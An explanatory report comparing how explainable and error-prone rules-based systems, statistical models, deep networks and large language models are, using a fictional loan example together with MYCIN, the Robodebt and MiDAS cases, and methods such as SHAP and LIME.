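# Rules-based systems, traditional machine learning, deep learning and large language models: how explainable they are and how they err

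## What are the four kinds of system, and how does each reach an output?

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes in information about a case and returns a decision, a score or a piece of text for someone to act on. Lenders use such programs to accept or refuse applicants, and hospitals use them to help read scans. There are four main kinds. In a rules-based system, people write the decision logic as explicit conditions and conclusions. In traditional machine learning, which usually means a statistical model, people choose the form of a calculation and an algorithm fits its numbers to past data. A deep neural network has many layers of learned numerical weights and builds its own internal features from the input. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

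LLMs are also deep neural networks, usually transformers, in which each token's representation draws on the tokens before it. They are a separate category here because they produce open-ended text, while other networks typically produce a label or a number. Below, "deep neural network" means only a network trained for a fixed task, such as classifying images.

The same loan application can go through all four kinds of system. The applicant earns 30,000 a year, owes 12,000 and has missed one payment. All the figures are fictional, including the weights and cut-offs that follow.

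### Rules-based systems

A rules-based system has a store of facts, a set of IF-THEN rules, and an engine that applies the rules to the facts. The *CLIPS User's Guide*, an introduction to a language for building such systems, describes the cycle. The engine compares the conditions of every rule with the facts in the store. When all of a rule's conditions match, the rule goes onto a list of candidates, the agenda. The engine takes the highest-priority rule off the agenda and carries out its actions, which programmers call firing the rule. Those actions can add new facts, the new facts can put more rules on the agenda, and the cycle runs until the agenda is empty. (The engine won't fire the same rule twice on the same fact. Otherwise the program would loop forever on its first match.)

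Suppose the lender has written two rules. The first divides debt by income and stores the result as a new fact. The second is "IF debt exceeds 35% of income, THEN refuse." The first rule fires and stores 40%, which meets the second rule's condition, so the second rule fires too. The missed payment has no effect because neither rule uses it, as anyone can see by reading them.

The result is less obvious when several rules match at once. If the lender adds a rule that approves existing customers, our applicant may match both an approval and a refusal, and the result can depend on which rule fires first. CLIPS lets the programmer set priorities. For ties, *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a chapter of the CLIPS documentation, lists seven ways of ordering the rules, one of them random. Sometimes a single fact activates several rules that neither priority nor strategy can separate. Their order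 then depends on how the engine is implemented, and the chapter warns programmers not to rely on it. A person could therefore understand every rule and still be unable to predict what the system will do.

### Statistical models

Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For the loan, with 0.40 as the ratio of debt to income and 1 as the number of missed payments:

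$$z = -3 + 4(0.40) + 0.8(1) = -0.6$$

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.6}} \approx 0.35$$

The model estimates the probability of default at about 35%. The lender refuses anyone above 30%, so the applicant is again refused, but for a different reason. Without the missed payment, z would fall to −1.4 and the probability to about 20%, and the applicant would get the loan. Under the hand-written rule, the missed payment made no difference. The lender chose the 30% cut-off rather than deriving it from the data, so the cut-off is a small hand-written rule on top of a statistical model. Real systems often combine the kinds in this way.

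A decision tree asks a series of questions about the inputs, such as whether debt is above 38% of income or whether the applicant has missed a payment. Each answer selects a branch, and the path ends at a leaf that holds, for example, the share of past borrowers with the same answers who defaulted. A path reads like a rule, except that an algorithm picked the questions and the cut-offs.

Lenders often get better predictions from gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by the trees before it. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this type on public records of about 396,000 loans from the peer-to-peer platform LendingClub, with 21 inputs per loan. Their settings allowed up to 10,000 trees with as many as 63 leaves each. A person can follow the path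 through any one tree, but following the sum of thousands is much harder, so the models called "statistical" vary widely in how readable they are.

### Deep neural networks

A neural network computes many weighted sums, arranged in layers, whereas logistic regression computes only one. Each unit in the first layer takes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The outputs of that layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer returns a score. Without the non-linear function, any number of layers would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum.

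During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's error on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. No one specifies what the units in the middle layers should compute, and the features they learn have no labels. In an image classifier, early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers to combinations of them.

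A network for the loan decision might have three inputs (income, debt, missed payments) and two middle layers of 100 units each. That is tiny by current standards, but it already contains 10,601 learned numbers. The network turns an application into a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off. An engineer could print every multiplication, but no line of the printout would show how much the debt figure affected the decision, because its effect depends on the values of the other inputs and on thousands of weights at once. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, goes as far as to say that nobody can conclusively attribute such a network's output to combinations of its inputs.

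In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast trained networks with conventional safety-critical systems. Engineers of a conventional system must be able to state and justify why it behaves safely. With a trained network, they have weights that worked on the training examples and hope those weights will work on similar cases.

### Large language models

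An LLM does not need the application as three tidy numbers. It can take the applicant's letter, together with an instruction to decide and give reasons. A program first cuts this text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The network then compresses the whole text so far into a single list of numbers, typically thousands of them. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives one raw score per candidate token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

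$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, this continues until the program draws a stop token or the text reaches a maximum length.

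Suppose the reply so far is "Your application is" and the only possible continuations are "refused", with a score of 2, "approved", with 1, and "incomplete", with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one in four replies to the same letter would approve the loan. Drawing the continuation at random in this way is one reason why repeated runs of an LLM can differ. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "refused" rises to 87%, and near zero the model picks the highest-scoring continuation almost every time. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) calls this last setting greedy decoding.

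With only two candidates, softmax reduces to the same function that turned −0.6 into 35% in the logistic regression, but the two percentages mean different things. The 35% is an estimate of how likely this borrower is to default, and a lender can check such estimates against actual defaults. The 67% is the probability that the word "refused" comes next in this piece of text. Aboulalaâ remarks that high probability means typical, not correct. The basic training objective rewards a good fit to the training text and has no term for whether a statement is true. Developers train their models further on instructions and graded answers, which shifts the probabilities towards useful and accurate text but doesn't change how the model gets from probabilities to words.

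The lender could also ask the LLM directly for a default probability. AlMarri and colleagues did something similar. They gave three open models (small by 2026 standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) the same 21 facts about each loan and asked for a probability of full repayment and a brief explanation. The models generate both the probability and the explanation as text. In this prompt the probability came first, so the words of the explanation could not have helped to produce it. Separately, the researchers asked the models whether each feature helps or harms an application, and the answers often did not match the feature's measured effect on the models' own predictions.

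For our applicant, the LLM might write a refusal that cites the high debt and the missed payment. Those reasons are sensible, but the way an LLM generates text does not guarantee that they produced the refusal.

### Four properties to compare

Traceability is how well a person can follow a decision trace, which is a record of the steps that led from a particular input to a particular output. The printout of the network's multiplications is such a record, but a loan officer could hardly follow it.

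Measurability of error is how precisely we can know how often a system is wrong. It doesn't depend on whether the error rate is low. It requires ground truth, which is the accepted correct answer for each test case, and suitable test cases. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, says accuracy figures should always come with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use.

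A hallucination is a specific, fluent statement that the system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. Determinism means that the same input and configuration always give the same output.

A system can have one of these four qualities without the rest, though people often treat them as a single quality such as "trustworthiness". In the loan example, suppose a clerk types 12,000 for a debt of 1,200. The refusal rule fires as written and leaves a perfect trace, but the lender turns away someone whose debt is 4% of income. A neural network with fixed weights and no random step can return the same score every time even though nobody can say why, and the lender can still measure its error rate on past loans without understanding the weights. With a CLIPS program that uses random ordering, a log can show which rule fired today, but a different one may fire tomorrow on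 the same input.

Hallucination is also separate from error. If the logistic regression rejects an applicant who would have repaid, that is an error, but its output contains no claim about the applicant beyond a probability. If the LLM's letter mentions three missed payments that never happened, that is a hallucination, even if refusal was the right decision. Randomness does not explain hallucination either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that an open-source model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt requested an answer only if it was known. At a temperature near zero, the same model might well have given the same wrong date three times.

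### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

"Explainability" and "interpretability", the two most common terms for this, have no agreed meaning, and some official bodies use them in opposite senses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote.

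*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a NIST report, illustrates the agency's usage with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. By that standard, z = −0.6 is part of the explanation of the loan refusal, and "lending to this person is too risky" is the interpretation.

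These different senses could cause trouble in a contract or a regulation. A lender with a duty of "explainability" might meet it in the Financial Stability Institute's sense by using a separate method to estimate which inputs drove a score. To meet it in NIST's sense, the lender would have to give an account of the mechanism. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change. Researchers don't agree on the terms either. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 10 of 15 interviewees took interpretability to mean understanding the model's internals, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors distinguish the terms and others use them interchangeably.

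ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses "explainability" for anything that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. This report uses the word in the same broad sense, with narrower terms where it needs to be more precise. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow without a second model to explain it, such as a single decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after the system has produced its output.

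A faithful explanation states what caused the output. In a March 2025 draft of the same specification, ISO/IEC made a similar distinction between a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, and a justification, which would be enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. "Your debt is 40% of your income" is a justification for refusing the loan under any of the four systems. For the hand-written rule it is also the rationale, and the rule itself proves this. For the LLM's letter, someone would have to find out whether the debt affected the decision.

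## Can a decision by hand-written rules be traced, and is the trace enough?

A rules-based system can usually give a complete decision trace, because the engine applies one rule at a time and can log each one as it fires. The form of the log depends on the direction in which the engine works. The lender's program in the loan example used forward chaining, meaning it worked from the facts towards a decision.

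In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as whether to refuse the applicant, and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. It finds the refusal rule, which depends on the ratio of debt to income, and then the rule that calculates that ratio from the two amounts. If no rule can supply a fact, the program prompts the user for it. JBoss, the open-source community behind a rule engine called Drools, describes forward chaining as reactive and data-driven, and backward chaining as passive and query-driven. Both methods would refuse our applicant, but a backward-chaining program would never prompt the user about the missed payment.

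### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, worked backwards from goals such as "identify the organism". Under one of its rules, if a bacterium was round and "gram-negative" (the result of a standard staining test), MYCIN concluded that it was *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. A certainty factor expresses how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

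Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, it built a "history tree" with a node for every goal. Each node recorded the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. A doctor could reply to any question by typing WHY, and the program would move up the tree and print the rule that needed the answer. If the doctor typed HOW, the program moved down the tree to whatever had established a fact.

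In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It prints Rule 37, lists three conditions already established, and gives the conclusion that would follow if the infection came from elsewhere. When the doctor types WHY again, the program gives the next goal up, which is to determine the organism's identity. When the doctor asks HOW it was established that the organism is gram-negative, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. MYCIN could also explain why it had *not* reached some conclusion by looking up the rules that would have led there and reporting what had blocked them.

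These explanations are faithful in the sense defined earlier, because they show the rules the program used to reach its decision. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* contrasts this approach with "canned text", an explanation that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to a piece of code. If someone later changes the code but not the text, the two may no longer match. A program that translates its own rules into English avoids this problem.

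When several rules match at once, a good trace also lists the rules that matched but did not fire. Suppose the lender's program receives the applicant's status as an existing customer first and the debt ratio second, and keeps the first decision it reaches. Under the default strategy in CLIPS, "depth", the newest match goes to the top of the agenda, so the refusal rule fires first. Under "breadth", the oldest match goes first and the applicant gets the loan. Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine*, the current manual for Drools, describes groups in which the first rule to fire removes all the others from the agenda. A log of fired rules alone would not show the applicant that the approval rule also matched and would have decided the case if it had fired first.

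A doctor can follow a trace without learning whether the advice is good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, tested the quality of the advice separately with a blinded comparison in 1979. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions graded all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

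The graders' verdicts on MYCIN's prescriptions were favourable 65% of the time. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two verdicts out of 80, across ten cases, so I read this as a draw with the Stanford specialists. The graders also disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The graders saw only the prescriptions, so the study supports MYCIN's advice but didn't test its explanations.

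### What the trace leaves out

When researchers tried to use MYCIN's explanations for teaching, the explanations proved weaker than they had seemed. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base did not include this reason. MYCIN could show a student that the rule had fired but could not explain why it was a good rule.

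The missing reason matters for treatment as well as teaching. A doctor who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth can break it when the infection might kill the child, but a program that has only the rule can't weigh damage to the teeth against the risk of death.

Other parts of the trace look like medical reasoning but aren't. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism and meningitis required the patient to be over 17. This condition was there only to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, but the trace printed it in the same format as the medical evidence. MYCIN also tried its rules in the order people had entered them, so it may have asked about alcoholism before steroids only because someone entered the alcoholism rule first.

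Clancey and a colleague rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN. It stored the relations between diseases explicitly and kept the strategy for diagnosis in separate rules, such as one for pursuing unusual causes after the common ones. Another program explained MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis by tying each to a step in the course of an infection. For example, it explained that alcoholism matters because the patient may breathe secretions from the throat into the lungs and has weaker defences. The rebuilding took many hours of interviews with the people who wrote the original rules, because the rules didn't record what their conditions were for.

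Swartout met the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. The program's trace would show, for example, that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The programmers had known such reasons when they wrote the code, but the code worked without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe contains baking powder.

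His solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote a new digitalis adviser. It started from a model of causes and effects in the body and a set of general principles, such as giving less of a drug when a patient's condition makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN kept a record of how it turned these into code. If a doctor asked why the new adviser asked for the patient's potassium level, the system could use this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis can both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the adviser lowers the dose when potassium is low.

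This is a much better answer, but if the people who supplied the causal model had the medicine wrong, XPLAIN would have justified a bad rule just as clearly. Clancey concedes a similar point about his own work in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). In the 1970s he had thought a rule's explanation objectively documented why the rule was correct. He now called it a design rationale written after the fact, which helps people interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right.

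### Which faults an exhaustive check can find

A coding error is a difference between the program and what its authors meant it to do. If the lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 35% of income, and a programmer types 53%, that is a coding error. A specification error is a mistake in what the authors meant. If the law forbids the lender to refuse anyone on grounds of debt below 45% of income, then a program that faithfully applies the 35% policy has a specification error. (The law is as fictional as the lender.)

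Gaps and contradictions are the easiest faults to find, because a computer can look for them without knowing anything about lending. Say the lender has three rules:

- Rule A refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 35% of income.
- Rule B approves existing customers.
- Rule C approves anyone whose debt is 35% of income or less and who has missed no payments.

A debt ratio can take infinitely many values, but the rules only check whether it is above 35%. That leaves three yes-or-no conditions and so eight kinds of applicant, which fit in a decision table.

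| Debt above 35%? | Missed a payment? | Existing customer? | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A, B | Conflict |
| Yes | Yes | No | A | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | A, B | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | A | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | B | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | None | Gap |
| No | No | Yes | B, C | Approve (twice) |
| No | No | No | C | Approve |

The three rules each sound sensible, but they contradict each other for two kinds of applicant and don't cover a new customer with modest debt and one missed payment. Because the table covers every combination, the check proves there are no other gaps or conflicts, which no number of sample applications could prove.

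Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, built a program that draws up such tables for ONCOCIN, a system that advised Stanford doctors on cancer treatment. One of their tables, for the dose of a single drug within one drug combination, also has three conditions and eight rows. The program found one conflict, two gaps and a pair of redundant rules in it. Redundancy is harmless if a system uses only the first rule that succeeds. But in a system like MYCIN, which adds up evidence, two redundant rules count the same evidence twice.

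A table for ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows, and one for twenty has more than a million. Suwa and colleagues kept their tables small by separately checking each set of rules that draw conclusions about the same thing in the same context. Rules also interact through chains, where one rule's conclusion is another's condition. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program, CHECK, that also looks for circular rules and for clauses that the system can never reach. An expert still has to review the results, because some apparent gaps are combinations that can't occur, such as a pregnant man.

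Changing the 35% in the lender's rules to 45%, as the fictional law requires, leaves the table with the same eight rows, the same conflicts and the same gap. The checker can't distinguish the lawful version from the unlawful one because it compares the rules only with each other, not with the law. It would miss a wrong dose in a medical rule for the same reason. Even a machine-checked proof that code meets its specification would not catch this kind of mistake in the specification itself.

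### Rules that fall out of step with the world

A rule that was right when written can also become wrong later. The Drools manual gives the example of an office that issues identity cards to adults and has written "age 18 or over" into its own rules. If the central government raises the age of adulthood to 21, someone has to tell the office, and the office has to change its rule before the law takes effect. The manual recommends that the government maintain one rule defining an adult, which other departments' rules can then use. This leaves fewer copies to become outdated, though a mistake in the shared rule would affect every department using it at once.

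Clinical alerts are rules in a patient record system that prompt doctors to order a test or reconsider a drug, and they can stop working without anyone noticing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The drug's internal code changed in another system, and nobody updated the alert rule to match. The alert still appeared for patients whose records had the old code, so it declined gradually and the fault went unnoticed for years.

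The other three failures had different causes. An accidental edit disabled an alert about lead screening for children, a software upgrade caused many spurious alerts, and a fault in an outside drug classification system led an alert to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one. Wright and colleagues also surveyed hospitals' chief medical information officers, and 93% of those who replied had seen at least one such malfunction.

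A decision table wouldn't have caught the amiodarone fault, because the rule was still consistent with all the others. Reading traces wouldn't have helped much either, since a doctor sees nothing to ask about when an alert fails to fire. Someone would have had to track how often each alert fired and ask why one was firing less often.

### Robodebt

The Australian welfare scheme Robodebt applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people, largely as its designers intended. It was meant to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes how it worked. The program divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average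 was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported, and if they couldn't, it demanded money back.

Take a student who earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Assume a simplified benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. (Only the division by 26 comes from the real scheme.) The student is entitled to the full 500 each time and owes nothing. The averaging works like this:

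$$\text{average income} = \frac{13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

$$\text{supposed entitlement} = 500 - 0.5\,(1{,}000 - 200) = 100$$

$$\text{false debt} = 13 \times (500 - 100) = 5{,}200$$

The arithmetic is correct and anyone could retrace it. The error is the assumption that people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight, which fails for casual workers, students and anyone who claims benefits because they have lost a job. Recipients then had to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips from years before, because the scheme pursued debts going back to 2010–11.

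Before the scheme began, the department responsible for social security policy compared the rule with the law and advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. After heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct.

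The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

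The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that where government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the business rules. That seems right to me, because an outsider can understand dividing by 26 and object to it. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about the averaging in 2017, but the scheme continued for another two years. He recalled thinking at the time that the government couldn't possibly have done it.

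### MiDAS

Michigan began automating fraud findings in 2013 with MiDAS, the computer system of the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. According to claimants who later sued, the system spread the earnings employers reported for each quarter evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent questionnaires about the discrepancies, and someone who didn't reply in time could receive a fraud finding by default. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, on top of repaying it.

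A finding of fraud requires more evidence than a finding of debt, because the person must have meant to deceive. A mismatch between two earnings figures can't show that intent, and neither can an unanswered questionnaire, which the claimant may never have seen. The agency eventually reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without any staff involvement and reversed about 93% of them. It also reversed about 44% of the findings it reviewed in which staff had played some part.

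## How well can a statistical model's prediction be explained?

Nobody chose the weights in the lender's logistic regression, so no author can explain what they are for. But anyone with the formula can follow the calculation exactly. The score of −0.6 is the sum of a constant of −3, 1.6 for debt at 40% of income, and 0.8 for the missed payment. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of default, which are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The missed payment therefore multiplies those odds by about 2.2, whatever else is in the application.

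This split compares the applicant with someone who has no debt and no missed payments, and it counts debt for twice as much as the missed payment. The result changes if the lender compares the applicant with the average applicant, who has debt of 25% of income and 0.2 missed payments. Debt then adds 4(0.40 − 0.25) = 0.60 and the missed payment adds 0.8(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, so the missed payment counts slightly more. Both splits are exact, so even for this simple model, which factor mattered most depends on the comparison chosen.

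A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem by giving a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender's 30% cut-off corresponds to log odds of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.847. If the missed payment stays and only the debt ratio r changes:

$$-3 + 4r + 0.8 = -0.847 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.338$$

The lender would have approved the applicant if their debt had been just under 34% of their income, or about 10,145 instead of 12,000. Anyone can check this by running the altered application through the formula. But the result doesn't show that paying off 1,855 would make this person any more likely to repay.

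### Additive models and the asthma pattern

In a logistic regression, every extra point of debt adds the same amount to the score. A generalised additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve fitted to the data:

$$\text{log odds} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Each curve is a graph that a person can read, and a prediction is the sum of the values read off the graphs. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) also added terms for some pairs of inputs and drew them as heat maps. They shifted every graph to average zero over the training patients, so each patient is measured against the average patient.

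They fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. They wanted to predict who needed a hospital bed and who could safely stay at home. In one of the model's graphs, having asthma *lowered* the predicted risk of dying.

Researchers had seen this pattern in the 1990s, when a rule-learning program produced it as an explicit rule. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had used the model to send asthmatics home, it would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

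The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind might be hidden inside. They used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. (Whether readable models cost accuracy in general is a separate question.)

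The newer additive model revealed two more suspicious patterns, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant "normal" or "not measured".

An expert can repair a bad term by flattening or redrawing its graph. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) flattens the graph for asthma, which gives asthmatics an average risk, and calls the edit conservative because their true risk may well be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model. The asthma term would then probably show a raised risk.

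All of these repairs need someone who already knows that the graph is wrong. Caruana and colleagues write that "the model is not causal". Its graph for cancer, which shows a higher risk, looks just as authoritative as the one for asthma, and a reader needs medical knowledge from outside the data to tell which is wrong.

A model can also have far too many terms to read through. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, but they could still sort the terms for one patient by how much each added to the risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of hospital visits, including 19 inpatient stays in the past year.

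### Trees and rules that look readable

Some conditions on the path through a small decision tree may have made no difference to the decision, even though the path looks like a complete reason for it. Suppose a lender's tree first checks for a missed payment and then, on both branches, refuses anyone with debt above 38% of income. It checks income itself only for people with lower debt. If an applicant has missed a payment and has debt above 38%, and the lender copies the path into a refusal letter, the letter will list the missed payment as a reason, although the applicant would have been refused without it.

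*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) used a logic solver to look for redundant conditions of this kind in trees learned from public datasets. The check finished within an hour for 175 classification trees built with the popular library scikit-learn. All of them had at least one redundant condition, and on average about a third of their conditions were redundant. Redundancy was less common in trees from another program, which searches for the best possible tree instead of building one greedily. Of its 177 trees, 135 had redundant conditions, and in those 135 an average of about 10% of the conditions were redundant.

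They also examined sets of IF-THEN rules that an algorithm had learned from data. Conflicts like those in the lender's decision table were common. In rule sets from the Orange toolkit, about half of all pairs of rules with different conclusions could match the same case. With another tool, Boomer, the figure was 99%, partly because Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules to improve its accuracy. But someone who reads one matching rule in such a set doesn't know the decision, because other rules may have outweighed it.

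### Shapley values

Predictions from gradient-boosted trees, such as the credit model that AlMarri and colleagues trained, are practically impossible to explain by reading the paths through the trees, so people who want an explanation usually use a post-hoc method. *It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) calls an explanation concordant if following it always gives the model's own result. Post-hoc methods only approximate this standard, which a readable model meets perfectly.

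One of the most popular is SHAP, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among the methods that UK financial firms use most. It borrows an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among players who had contributed to it in different combinations. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is the prediction. The score of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

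Here F is the set of all inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S are fixed at this applicant's values and the others vary. The method fixes the inputs at the applicant's values one at a time, measures how much each one changes the average prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a boosted-tree model predicts an average risk of 10% without the applicant's debt or missed payment as inputs. The average rises to 20% with debt alone, 15% with the missed payment alone, and 45% with both.

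| Order of revealing | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 10 points | 25 points |
| Missed payment first | 30 points | 5 points |
| Average | 20 points | 15 points |

The two scores add up to 35 points, the full rise from 10% to 45%. Separately, the two facts add only 10 and 5 points. The other 20 appear only when both are present, and the method splits them equally between the two scores, so the scores don't show that the combination mattered. Someone who sees "debt: 20 points" might expect the estimate to fall to 25% if debt were left out, but it would fall to 15%.

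Calculating exact scores also requires a value for every subset of inputs, and the 21 inputs in that credit model have over two million subsets. Fast exact methods exist for some kinds of model, but SHAP generally estimates the scores.

Explanation is harder when inputs are correlated, because someone must decide how the "unknown" inputs should vary. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have high debt, and the same applicants have missed a payment. The model uses only debt and estimates 40% for high debt and 10% for low debt, so its average estimate is 25%.

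For an applicant with high debt and a missed payment, the method can fill in the unknown debt from other people who have missed a payment. All of them have high debt, so the missed payment alone moves the estimate to 40%, and each input scores 7.5 points. The missed payment scores as much as debt even though the model doesn't use it, because the scores reflect patterns in the data as well as the model. If the method fills in debt from all applicants instead, the missed payment correctly scores zero and debt scores 15. But the scores then depend partly on the model's predictions for people with low debt and a missed payment, and there are no such people in the data.

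### LIME and the search for counterfactuals

LIME, another common method, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the original model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real application, and reports the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the weaknesses of post-hoc methods, since a small change in the input can lead to a drastically different explanation. This can happen with trees because their outputs move in steps. Suppose the estimate jumps when debt passes 38% of income and is flat on either side. If LIME varies debt by up to one point in its copies of an applicant at 40%, every copy stays above the step, and debt gets a weight of about zero. If it varies debt by up to five points, some copies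 cross the step, and debt may look like the main reason. Even with one-point changes, debt would look like a major factor for an applicant at 38.5%, although the model gives both applicants the same estimate. The copies are also random, so a second run can produce a different explanation.

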